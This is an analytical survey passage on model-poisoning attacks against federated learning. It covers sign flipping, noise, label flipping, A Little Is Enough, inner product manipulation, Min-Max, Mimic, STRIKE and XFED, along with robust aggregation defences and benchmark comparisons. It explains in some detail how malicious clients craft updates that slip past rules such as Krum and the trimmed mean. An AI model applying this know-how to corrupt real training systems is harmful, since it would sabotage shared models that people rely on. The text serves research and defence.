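If g stays roughly the same from round to round, the honest pushes add up to 0.8g × T after T rounds. Independent noise adds up only to about √T times its size in one round, because much of it cancels. With noise of length 10 from each dishonest client, the noise in the average is 1.25 times as long as the honest part after one round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 10 for the noise and 80 for the honest part, so the noise has shrunk to an eighth. Sign flipping with λ = 10 does not cancel, and after 100 rounds it has turned a total of 80 in the right direction into 120 in the wrong one. (The server multiplies all these totals by the learning rate.)

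Blanchard and colleagues' convergence proof for their robust rule, Krum, uses learning rates that exploit this difference. Over an endless run, the rates must add up to infinity but their squares to a finite number, as with a rate of 1/t in round t. The model can then travel any distance if the pushes are in the same direction, but the total effect of independent noise of a fixed size stays limited. Lowering the learning rate this way also limits the random attack, but not sign flipping above the threshold, because its push is consistent.

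However, this works only if the server applies the learning rate. In FedAvg the clients apply it during local training, so lowering it shrinks the honest updates but not the noise. Zhang and colleagues divided the learning rate by 100 halfway through training and by 100 again at 80%. Noise of a fixed size would therefore be far larger relative to the honest updates at the end of training than at the beginning.

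Honest updates also shrink as the model approaches its best version, because there is less to correct. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason the Gaussian attack can disrupt training. Treating g as constant is a fair approximation early in training, but later the effect of the noise depends on how the error behaves near its minimum.

### How each attack changes the error

Let F(w) be the model's average error and v the average gradient that the server uses. For a small learning rate η, the error after the step is approximately

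F(w − ηv) ≈ F(w) − η(g · v) + ½η²c|v|²

The dot product g · v is positive if v points broadly the same way as g and negative if it points the opposite way. The curvature c is how quickly the slope changes along v, and |v| is the length of v. Blanchard and colleagues bound the change in error with the same two terms, one linear in v and one proportional to its squared length.

A directed attack changes the linear term, so doubling its size doubles its effect. Random noise averages out of the linear term and, on average, raises the error only through the squared term. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples its effect, but the effect starts out tiny because η² is much smaller than η. If the curvature were zero, noise would not raise the error on average.

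Suppose the error is bowl-shaped, equal to half the squared distance from the best model, so that c is 1 in every direction and the gradient is as long as the distance. The model starts at distance 1, where the error is 0.5, and η is 0.1. One round lowers the error to 0.405 without an attack, and to 0.423 with four zero updates. The table shows the average error under the other two attacks. The noise has the same length in every round, while the sign-flipped update is always λ times as long as the current honest gradient.

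| Length of each false update at the start | Noise, 1 round | Noise, 100 rounds | Sign flipping, 1 round | Sign flipping, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.0003 | 0.442 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.424 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.428 | 0.033 | 0.627 | 3.5 billion |
| 100 | 0.923 | 3.3 | 4.263 | over 10⁹² |

The errors in the last column are enormous because the bowl keeps getting steeper, so the honest gradient and its flipped copy both grow as the model moves away. But a real classifier's accuracy cannot fall below zero, however large its error becomes.

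In the first row, noise does slightly more lasting harm than sign flipping. A flipped gradient shrinks as the model improves, and with λ = 1 it only slows the model's approach to the minimum. Noise stays the same size, so it keeps pushing the model away from the minimum and leaves a small error that further training doesn't remove. So for weak attacks on clients with similar data, a wrong direction isn't always worse in the end, but it becomes much worse once λ passes the threshold.

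Random noise also does more damage when it persists. Suppose the four clients all send the same random vector of length 1 in every round. The copies no longer cancel, so they contribute 0.2 to the average instead of 0.1, always in the same direction. The model drifts until the honest clients' updates offset this contribution, at a distance of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, where the error is 0.031. That is about 100 times the error left by independent noise of the same length, even though the shared direction was random.

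### When random noise destroys the model

Large enough random noise overwhelms the honest clients, because its effect grows with the square of its size. In the bowl, the error rises from its starting value of 0.5 once each dishonest client sends noise longer than about 39. In a model with 60,000 parameters, noise with σ = 0.16 per parameter is that long. Sign flipping needs a length of only 4 to do the same, but plain averaging doesn't limit length, so a client can send noise of length 100 or 10,000.

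If the server applies the learning rate η, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the final error under noise of length 100 from about 3.3 to 0.3. Real networks may not recover as well, because their loss, unlike the bowl, doesn't always slope back toward the minimum. If noise moves a network far from its trained parameters, its outputs may hardly respond to small parameter changes, and the honest gradients may then be too weak to repair it.

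The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, an undated project page, reports an example of such a collapse, in which plain averaging finished with 9.8% accuracy on MNIST under a Gaussian attack, its worst result against any attack in the set. A model that answered "0" every time would score exactly the same, because 980 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are zeros. The page is weak evidence for any finer comparison, but this result fits the arithmetic. Noise can do more damage than a directed attack if it is large enough, because "random" describes only the direction of an update, not its size.

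### Scaling up a label-flipped update

Attackers can also enlarge an update trained on poisoned data. García-Márquez and colleagues test an attack in which dishonest clients give random labels to some of their examples, train on them as usual and multiply the resulting update by n/η, where η is the server's learning rate in FedOpt. The researchers set η to 1.

The factor n/η cancels the averaging. Let w be the current model and w′ the model that one dishonest client has trained on its false labels. The client sends (n/η)(w′ − w), and the server computes

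new model = w + (η/n) × (sum of honest updates) + (η/n) × (n/η) × (w′ − w)

The last term is w′ − w, so the new model is w′ plus the honest contribution. García-Márquez and colleagues assume that the honest clients have nearly finished learning, so their updates are close to zero and the dishonest client's model replaces the shared one almost exactly. With 20 clients and η = 1, the factor is 20. Without it, the same client would move the shared model only a twentieth of the way towards w′. Earlier in training, the replacement is less exact because 0.95 of an ordinary honest update is added to w′.

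The factor of 20 is for a single dishonest client. If four clients each multiplied similar updates by 20, the shared model would move about four times as far as needed to reach w′.

A client that scales up its update moves the shared model further, but its false labels still determine the direction. Suppose one of 20 clients with similar data reverses 60% of its labels. Only 3% of the labels in the pooled data are then false, too few to change most predictions. But if the client makes its update 20 times larger so that its own model replaces the shared one, the new model has been trained on labels that are 60% false and should get most examples wrong. If the client instead redraws half its labels at random from ten classes, about 55% of the examples in each class keep the true label, and each wrong label gets about 5%. The replacement model could then still be fairly accurate, even with the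 same scaling.

Random labels push the model much more consistently than Gaussian noise does, at least once the model has learned something. If a ten-class model is 95% sure of the right answer and all the labels are random, the average gradient for the right class is its probability minus its share of the labels, or 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. This always pushes the model towards being less sure. García-Márquez and colleagues' description of the updates from randomly labelled data as virtually random is therefore doubtful.

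With two classes, label flipping is even closer to sign flipping. When the model gives the true class a probability p, a flipped label pushes the model p/(1 − p) times as hard as a true one, in the opposite direction, so it acts like sign flipping with λ = p/(1 − p). If four of 20 clients flip all their labels, λ reaches the threshold of 4 at p = 0.8, which is where training settles. If p drops below 0.8, λ drops below 4 and the honest clients outweigh the attackers again. A client that writes its own updates can keep λ at 10 however bad the model gets.

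## What changes when the server limits unusual updates?

Under plain averaging, a client can gain influence by sending a larger update. Robust aggregation first removes that advantage, and four rules show the main ways to do so. Client i's update is uᵢ, and its entry at parameter j, also called a coordinate, is uᵢⱼ. As before, f of the n clients are dishonest.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

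resultⱼ = median(u₁ⱼ, u₂ⱼ, …, uₙⱼ)

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The server sorts the n values, drops the β lowest and the β highest, and averages the rest:

resultⱼ = (sum of the remaining values)/(n − 2β)

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules. If most clients are honest, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. So does the trimmed mean, as long as β is at least f.

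Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Each update gets a score:

score(i) = sum of |uᵢ − uₖ|² over the n − f − 2 updates uₖ nearest to uᵢ

The server applies only the update with the lowest score. That update must have many close neighbours, but the method doesn't limit any one coordinate. In a variant called Multi-Krum, the server averages several low-scoring updates.

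Norm clipping leaves directions alone and shortens every update that is longer than a threshold τ:

result = (1/n) × sum of uᵢ × min(1, τ/|uᵢ|)

The dishonest clients can now contribute at most fτ/n to the average, whatever they send. In the earlier example of four sign-flipping clients among 20, if τ equals the length of an honest update, the server shortens each −10g update to −g, and the average is 0.6g instead of −1.2g.

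### One coordinate, ten clients

Suppose eight honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 for some parameter. Their mean is 1.0. Two dishonest clients each send one value, the trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest values, and the clipping threshold is 1.5.

| Rule | False values −50 and +50 | Two of −50 | Two of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.80 | −9.20 | 0.92 |
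| Norm clipping | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 0.9 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.9 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.8 |

Under the trimmed mean, if two attackers send −50, the server drops both values along with the two highest honest values, 1.2 and 1.4, leaving nothing to offset the low honest values. Two false values of 0.6 do the same harm, even though an honest client also sent 0.6. If one attacker sends −50 and the other sends +50, their effects cancel because the server drops one honest value from each end. Attackers therefore gain nothing by sending more extreme values, but they still do more harm when they push the average in the same direction.

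A bias of 0.1 can do more damage later in training, because honest gradients shrink as the model improves but their spread may not. When the honest mean is 1.0, the bias slows training by only a tenth. If every honest value drops by 0.9, the mean becomes 0.1 and the spread stays the same. Two false values at the low end then bring the trimmed mean to exactly zero, and the model stops moving. If the honest mean falls further, the model moves backwards.

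More training rounds don't help, because the attackers can repeat the same bias in every round. If the error is quadratic with curvature c, a constant bias b keeps the model b/c away from its best version, which leaves an error of b²/(2c).

### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the first attack built on this idea. The dishonest clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from their own clean updates. They then all send the same update, in which every parameter is a small number z of standard deviations from its mean.

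How far can they go? Suppose ten of 50 clients are dishonest and want their shared value, slightly above the honest mean, to be the median. At least 26 clients must then be at or above it. Ten of those are the attackers, so 16 of the 40 honest clients must lie higher still, and 24/40 must lie below. In a normal distribution, 60% of values lie below a point about 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so z is about 0.25. With 24 dishonest clients only two honest ones need to lie higher, and z rises to about 1.4. (The formula in the paper's first version divides by all 50 clients rather than the 40 honest ones. It gives 34/50 in the first case and a z of 0.47, which looks too high.)

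Krum fails for a different reason, which is that a false update near the mean can be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of d coordinates, with standard deviation s. The squared distance between two of them is then about 2ds². If a false update lies z standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate, its squared distance from an honest update is only about (1 + z²)ds². For z = 0.25 this is 1.06ds², roughly half the squared distance between two honest updates. The false update therefore gets a lower score than any honest one, and several identical copies of it lower that score further.

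In their 2019 tests on CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues made a fifth of the 51 clients dishonest and set z to 1, which is beyond the bound for the median. They report that accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan (a combination of Krum and a trimmed mean), 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative drops, because the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. They equal about 39, 31, 27 and 17 percentage points.

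The Krum figure fits the explanation above. A 66% relative drop from 59.6% accuracy leaves about 20%, close to the 20.9% that Baruch and colleagues measured when they had every client shift its parameters by one standard deviation. Krum therefore seems to have chosen the false update nearly every time.

The false update in this attack does damage by pushing the same way for many rounds, like the repeated random vector in the previous section, rather than by reversing the gradient. In the first version, it adds a positive amount to every parameter, whichever way that parameter should move. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses the same formula for this attack and the next one, with every dishonest client sending an estimate of the honest gradient plus a multiple of a vector *a*. In this attack, *a* is the negative of the standard deviations,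 while in the next it is the negative of the gradient itself.

That second attack is inner product manipulation, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) used in *Fall of Empires* to exploit a gap in earlier proofs. Those proofs limited the distance between the server's result and the true gradient g, but the error falls only if the dot product of the two is positive. Suppose the result can be up to 0.5 away from g. If g has length 2, every possible result has a positive dot product with g. Once g has shrunk to length 0.1, some possible results have a negative one.

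Xie and colleagues proved that the median can have the wrong sign when honest clients outnumber dishonest ones by one. The attackers put all their values on the wrong side of the honest ones, so the median is the most extreme honest value on that side. It has the wrong sign on average if the honest mean is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), where n is the number of clients, f is the number of dishonest ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the honest values. With 25 clients, 12 of them dishonest, this threshold is about 0.29σ.

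Small false values can defeat Krum. In Xie and colleagues' example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three dishonest ones send −0.1. The honest mean is 0.22, but Krum returns −0.1. The three false values are identical and close to the two lowest honest values, so they get the best score.

Xie and colleagues tested Krum and the median on CIFAR-10 in 2019. The dishonest clients sent −ε times the average honest gradient. Krum withstood the attack at ε = 10, where the false updates were far from all honest ones, but failed when ε was small. This explains why it had passed Blanchard and colleagues' test, in which attackers sent a very long reversed gradient. The median failed for positive ε, and training stalled even at ε = 0. But 11 of 25 clients were dishonest in the Krum test and 12 in the median test, the most each rule can tolerate in theory, so little can be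 inferred from these results about smaller groups of attackers.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks for particular rules. Let w be the model that the server would compute in a round without an attack and w′ the one it computes under attack. Let sⱼ be +1 if parameter j would have risen and −1 if it would have fallen. The attackers try to maximise

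s₁(w₁ − w′₁) + s₂(w₂ − w′₂) + … + s_d(w_d − w′_d)

which is the total distance by which they push the parameters back. Fang and colleagues call this directed deviation. Against the trimmed mean and the median, they prove that any values beyond the honest extreme on the wrong side achieve the maximum. The table above shows the same thing, with −50 and 0.6 equally harmful. Values near the extreme are simply harder to spot. Against Krum, one dishonest client sends a model displaced in the wrong direction and the others send near-copies of it, so that it has close neighbours.

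Their 2019 experiments used 100 clients with moderately heterogeneous data, of whom 20 were dishonest, and neural networks. With partial knowledge the attackers saw only their own clients' clean models, while with full knowledge they saw everyone's. Subtracting the error rates gives these attack impacts in percentage points:

| Dataset | Rule | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
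| MNIST | Krum | 64 | 66 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 8 | 17 |
| MNIST | Median | 22 | 26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 74 | 75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 16 | 18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median | 12 | 20 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | Krum | 44 | 52 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | Trimmed mean | 52 | 52 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | Median | 40 | 46 |

The server knew exactly how many clients were dishonest, which favours the defence, but the attackers knew the aggregation rule. Krum does worst on the two easier datasets, probably because the server adopts a false model whole instead of averaging it with others. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested the same attack on MNIST, again with 20% dishonest clients. Accuracy fell by 21 points under the trimmed mean, 14 under the median and only 12 under Multi-Krum, which suggests that averaging several selected updates removes much of Krum's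 weakness. The comparison with the 2019 results is rough, though, because the models and the division of data differed.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, do not require attackers to know the server's aggregation rule. Each attack limits how far a false update may lie from the honest ones, and the attackers move it as far as they can in a harmful direction within that limit. In Min-Max, the false update's distance from any honest update may not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to all the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update. In Mouri and colleagues' MNIST tests, both attacks lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points under the median and the trimmed mean.

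In the Mimic attack, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi published in 2022, all the dishonest clients copy one honest client's update instead of inventing their own. The example with two false values of 0.6 is a Mimic attack on a single coordinate. An honest client computed every update the server receives, so the server cannot expose the attackers by examining updates one by one. Copying works best when clients have different data, because the copied client then represents only part of what the model should learn.

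### Why noise and uneven data help the attackers

All these attacks depend on how much honest clients' updates differ. Doubling the spread in the ten-client example, so that the honest values run from 0.2 to 1.8, doubles the bias in the trimmed mean from 0.1 to 0.2. In the published version of their paper, Baruch and colleagues say their attack requires high variance between clients' gradients.

The disagreement comes partly from the random batches behind each gradient and partly from differences in the clients' data. If the two are independent, the variance of a coordinate is

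variance = variance between clients + (variance per example)/(batch size)

Larger batches reduce the second term but not the first.

Clients' updates also seem to differ more on harder tasks. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues had every client shift its parameters by half a standard deviation, and accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They argue that when clients learn MNIST, their updates quickly come to point in similar directions. Mouri and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2026, when Baruch and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 7 points on MNIST and 39 on CIFAR-10.

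Yin and colleagues' guarantees show why the rules looked safer in theory. Suppose each client holds N examples and all data are IID. For a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) error, the trimmed mean then leaves the model's parameters wrong by an amount that grows in proportion to

(1/√N) × (f/n + 1/√n)

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better. The term f/n is the attackers' share, and the factor 1/√N shrinks it as clients get more data. With heterogeneous data this no longer holds, because clients keep disagreeing however many examples each of them has.

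The formula also leaves out the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can exceed the best possible error by a factor of √d. Both rules work on each coordinate separately, so shifts too small to detect in any one coordinate can add up to a large change across all d.

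According to the NeurIPS 2019 meta-review of Baruch and colleagues' paper, some of the rules the paper attacked may still be robust in their intended setting. The proofs for these rules are correct, but a neural network trained on small batches often doesn't meet their assumptions.

### Momentum, grouping and a trusted reference

A small bias is easier to detect over many rounds than in one. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server needs some kind of memory. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone reshuffled the clients' identities in each round. That includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such method there is a problem on which the attackers can keep the error at or above a multiple of

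δσ²/μ

even after endless training. Here δ is the share of dishonest clients, σ² the variance of the honest gradients and μ the curvature of the bowl. In the proof's setting all clients have the same kind of data, so heterogeneity isn't needed for this failure.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient, each client sends a running average, for example

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest gradient

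If the noise is independent between rounds, its standard deviation in this average settles at √(0.1/1.9), or about 23% of its original size, while a bias that repeats every round keeps its full size. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations of the original noise would therefore equal about 1.1 standard deviations of the averaged noise. The attackers can reduce their bias to stay hidden, but a smaller bias does less harm.

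*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) likewise proves that momentum lowers the variance of honest gradients relative to their length, and reports that it counters both attacks from 2019. But momentum works only if the same clients return, because a phone that the server selects once has no earlier gradients to average. Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that the dishonest clients stay the same throughout, and show that no algorithm can converge if a different group can be dishonest in each round. Momentum also can't average away a lasting difference between two honest clients' data.

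Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a new rule, centred clipping. Ordinary norm clipping limits an update's distance from zero. Centred clipping limits its distance from a reference v, such as the previous round's result:

result = v + (1/n) × sum of (uᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/|uᵢ − v|)

The server can repeat the calculation, using the result as the new v. If v is already close to the honest mean, τ can be small, and dishonest clients can move the result only a little. If v is poor or τ does not suit the spread of honest updates, the server clips honest clients too. Centred clipping is not enough by itself. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues' attack significantly reduced accuracy for every robust rule without momentum, including centred clipping.

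Bucketing deals with heterogeneous data. The server puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance, so the honest averages lie closer together. But one dishonest client contaminates its whole group. With four dishonest clients among 20, up to four of the ten pairs are contaminated, so the contaminated share can rise from 20% to 40%. Bucketing therefore works only if the original share of dishonest clients is well below what the robust rule can tolerate.

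FLTrust gives the server an opinion of its own about the right direction. The server holds a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it in each round to get a reference update u₀. Each client then receives a trust score:

trustᵢ = max(0, cosine of the angle between uᵢ and u₀)

The server rescales all updates to the length of u₀ and averages them, weighted by these scores. A reversed update gets a weight of zero, and a very long one gains nothing from its length. This assumes that the root data resemble the clients' data. If the server has no examples of a class that only a few clients hold, those clients' honest updates may point away from u₀ and receive little weight.

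### Skewed gradients

Most of the rules above rely on the updates where they are densest. Karimireddy and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can give the server a wrong result even without an attacker. If honest clients' values have the density 3/x⁴ for x above 1, their mean is 1.5 but their median is 1.26, and adding more clients does not close the gap.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found the same kind of lopsidedness in real training. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, ran FedAvg without an attack and plotted the updates. A dense group of updates lay to one side of the average. Their attack, STRIKE, places the false updates inside this group. The server then treats the dense group as the honest majority and may discard the outlying honest clients, whose data it needs most. The attackers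 must know the honest updates to find this group.

Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with six earlier attacks against seven defences on three datasets. STRIKE lowered accuracy the most in all 21 cases, but its lead varied widely. On FEMNIST with 20% dishonest clients, accuracy under the DnC defence was at least 75% with every earlier attack but 17.6% with STRIKE. On CIFAR-10, STRIKE beat the best earlier attack by less than two percentage points against five of the seven defences. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lead is smaller there because CIFAR-10 is less skewed. They also found that the lead narrows as clients' data become more alike.

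The tables don't include accuracy without an attack, so STRIKE's impact in percentage points is unknown. This matters most for centred clipping on ImageNet-12, a set of photographs in 12 classes. Accuracy was between 8% and 21% under all seven attacks, and random guessing would give 8.3%. Accuracy may have been low because the rule or its settings suited the data badly.

With bucketing added, STRIKE was still the most damaging attack on ImageNet-12 against three of the defences, and only Min-Sum matched it against three others. A related method, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. Under STRIKE, mixing lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 39.6% with the median and from 53.4% to 38.9% with DnC. Averaging an update with its neighbours probably pulls it further towards the dense group, which contains the attackers' updates. Liu and colleagues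 did not test a defence that has its own clean data, such as FLTrust, which judges updates by direction instead of density.

### Attackers who do not communicate

Many of the attacks above require the dishonest clients to share their updates or agree on a common one. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for a large number of hacked phones, so they designed XFED to work without this coordination. Each dishonest client trains normally, then shifts its result in the opposite direction. It chooses a plausible size for the shift based on how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds.

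The attackers push in nearly the same direction even though they don't communicate. In Mouri and colleagues' notation, the result is the client's whole trained model, and all clients began the round from the same model. If the result were only the difference between the starting and trained models, clients with similar data would still compute similar differences, and five of the six datasets were IID by default. The attack is therefore not evidence that attackers can succeed while pushing in different directions.

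Mouri and colleagues claim that the stronger version of XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases and that no defence except FLTrust stops it. Their results, all with 20% dishonest clients, support this for some defences. On MNIST the attack lowered accuracy by 80 points under Clipped-Clustering, which sorts updates into groups, and by 81 under SignGuard, which also uses the signs of their entries. Under older rules the loss was much smaller, at 12 points for the median, 13 for Multi-Krum and 15 for the trimmed mean, compared with 81 for plain averaging. Fang and colleagues' attack did more harm than XFED under the median and the trimmed mean, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The main comparison leaves out worker momentum, centred clipping and bucketing, so it is unclear how well XFED would work against them.

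XFED lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 points against FLTrust in the eight main tests. No other attack that Mouri and colleagues tried against FLTrust lowered accuracy by more than about 12 points, although none was tailored to that defense. They object that a root dataset breaks the basic principle of federated learning that the server should not store clients' data. But an operator could collect or buy a few examples without taking them from clients. Making sure that those examples represent clients whose data the operator has never seen is harder.

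## Which attacks do most damage in side-by-side tests?

Few experiments run label flipping, random noise and directed attacks on the same model with the same clients. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *FedSecurity*, did so under plain averaging. Ten clients used FedAvg to train ResNet-20, an image network, on CIFAR-10. They held uneven mixes of classes, and one of them was dishonest. It used one of four attacks:

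- In zero mode, it sent a model whose parameters were all zero.
- In random mode, it sent a model whose parameters were random numbers.
- In flipping mode, it reversed its own update, which is sign flipping with λ = 1.
- In label flipping, it relabelled cats as trucks and birds as cars, then trained as normal.

Random mode lowered accuracy most, and zero mode also lowered it substantially. Flipping mode did much less harm, and label flipping did the least. Han and colleagues published the accuracies only as curves, so the gaps are hard to state in percentage points.

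This result is consistent with the argument that a wrong direction does more damage than noise, because random mode is partly a directed attack, and a large one. The dishonest client replaces the whole model rather than the update. If the shared model is w, sending a model of all zeros amounts to an update of −w, which is usually much longer than an honest update and always points back towards zero. With one dishonest client among ten, the server's new model is 0.9 times the average honest model, so the attack shrinks the model by a tenth in every round. Sending a random model r amounts to an update of r − w, which is the same pull towards zero with noise added.

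Flipping mode was weak for the opposite reason. With one dishonest client in ten, the reversal threshold is λ = 9, so an attack with λ = 1 should mainly slow training. Label flipping affected only two of the ten classes, and one client in ten is unlikely to hold most of the cat or bird examples.

The damage from random mode largely disappeared once the server checked the updates. In the same 2023 experiments, Multi-Krum, which averaged five of the ten models, brought accuracy back close to its level without an attack. It worked about equally well with one, two or three dishonest clients. Against label flipping, no rule raised accuracy more than slightly, and RFA, which takes a kind of median of whole models, lowered it. Han and colleagues compared all four attacks only once, because they used random mode, the strongest, for most of their later tests.

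### Fifteen attacks in one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark is much larger. It combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. Seven of the attacks corrupt training data, but six of those are backdoors, which are barely meant to lower accuracy. That leaves label flipping and eight model-poisoning attacks. For each attack, the table gives the mean accuracy over all defences, both algorithms and both data splits. The impact is the difference between this mean and the mean without an attack.

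| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST impact | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | – | 71.2% | – |
| Label flipping (targeted) | 91.5% | 3.6 | 70.1% | 1.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 28.6 | 50.3% | 20.9 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 37.2 | 54.2% | 17.0 |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6% | 37.5 | 70.1% | 1.1 |
| Inner product manipulation | 56.4% | 38.7 | 65.5% | 5.7 |
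| Fang and colleagues | 60.9% | 34.2 | 50.5% | 20.7 |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 34.8 | 65.7% | 5.5 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 37.8 | 65.7% | 5.5 |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 1.4 | 65.5% | 5.7 |

On MNIST, six directed attacks lower accuracy by amounts within five points of one another, and Gaussian noise lowers it somewhat less. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues' attack and Gaussian noise do the most damage, while A Little Is Enough has almost no effect. Label flipping looks nearly harmless on both datasets.

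The label-flipping figures are hard to compare with the others because Zhang and colleagues ran only the targeted version. The trained models gave the attacker's intended label to 26.6% of the attacked examples on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10. If those examples all came from one of the ten classes, the errors would lower overall accuracy by about 2.7 and 0.9 points, close to the measured drops of 3.6 and 1.1. The benchmark's default setting for data poisoning also leaves about two thirds of a dishonest client's examples unchanged. In 2026, Shrestha and Joshi found that untargeted flipping lowered accuracy on MNIST about as much as Gaussian noise does in this table.

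An average over defences can also combine very different outcomes. A mean accuracy of about 50% could mean that accuracy fell to 50% under every rule, or that it stayed at 75% under five of eight rules and fell to 10%, the level of guessing, under the other three. The second is more likely for Gaussian noise and sign flipping. Zhang and colleagues report that rules such as Krum and the median contain both attacks well, while several rules that only look for outliers do not. A high average impact for noise therefore reflects severe damage under the rules that fail to stop it, and does not show that noise gets past most defences.

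Zhang and colleagues also did not match the strength of the attacks. They followed the settings in the original papers as closely as they could, so the noise variance and the sign-flipping multiplier come from separate studies with different aims. They used the version of Fang and colleagues' attack designed to beat Krum, which may do less damage against other aggregation rules than a version designed for those rules.

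That attack was also by far the slowest. On evenly shuffled MNIST data with FedSGD, it took 97 times as long as normal training because the attackers repeatedly search for an update that Krum will accept. Mean accuracy in that setting was 67.6% under this attack and 51.5% under sign flipping, which requires almost no extra computing.

### Why the order differs between MNIST and CIFAR-10

The impact of A Little Is Enough changes the most, from 37.5 points on MNIST to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the standard formula for the size of the shift, z, which they say gave too small a value on CIFAR-10. But that formula depends only on the total number of clients and the number that are dishonest, so it cannot give a smaller z just because the pictures are harder to classify.

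This is probably because the two datasets had different shares of dishonest clients. The benchmark lists two settings, 24 dishonest clients out of 50 and 4 out of 20, and the results make most sense if the first applies to MNIST and the second to CIFAR-10. As shown earlier, 24 dishonest clients out of 50 can use a z of about 1.4 against the median. By the same calculation, 4 out of 20 can use a z of only about 0.16.

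Tests by Baruch and colleagues (2019) and Mouri and colleagues (2026) also suggest that small, consistent shifts do more harm on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The reverse order in the benchmark would be surprising if the share of dishonest clients were the same.

A larger share of dishonest clients should strengthen directed attacks more than noise. If the number of attackers rises from 5 to 24, a push they all share becomes 4.8 times as large, but the combined length of their independent noise grows only by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2. When Zhang and colleagues made this change on MNIST with 50 clients, accuracy fell by 15% under Gaussian noise, 35% under sign flipping and 31% under Fang and colleagues' attack. This could explain why noise does less damage than six directed attacks on MNIST but ranks first on CIFAR-10.

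The defences' mean accuracies also fit this explanation. The next table shows them under model poisoning for plain averaging and seven other rules. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates furthest out along it.

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
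| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |

On CIFAR-10, all seven robust rules beat plain averaging. On MNIST, Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence at all. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of dishonest clients and n is the total number of clients. The CIFAR-10 test comfortably met this condition, with 4 dishonest clients out of 20 (10 < 20), but the MNIST test did not, with 24 out of 50 (50 < 50). The difference in results is therefore probably due in part to whether the defences were working within their limits, rather than to the datasets.

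The row for plain averaging also has the benchmark's only results for undefended models. Their accuracy averaged 62.4% on MNIST and 57.2% on CIFAR-10 under model poisoning, compared with 89.6% and 64.2% under data poisoning. The arithmetic suggests that each model-poisoning average includes one run without an attack, so the true averages are probably two to four points lower. The comparison supports the view that model poisoning lowers accuracy more, but it doesn't show the effect of label flipping separately because six of the seven data-poisoning attacks are backdoors. Zhang and colleagues did not publish undefended accuracy for each attack, which would have been the most direct test of whether sending noise does more damage than pushing the model in a wrong direction.

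### The effect of uneven data

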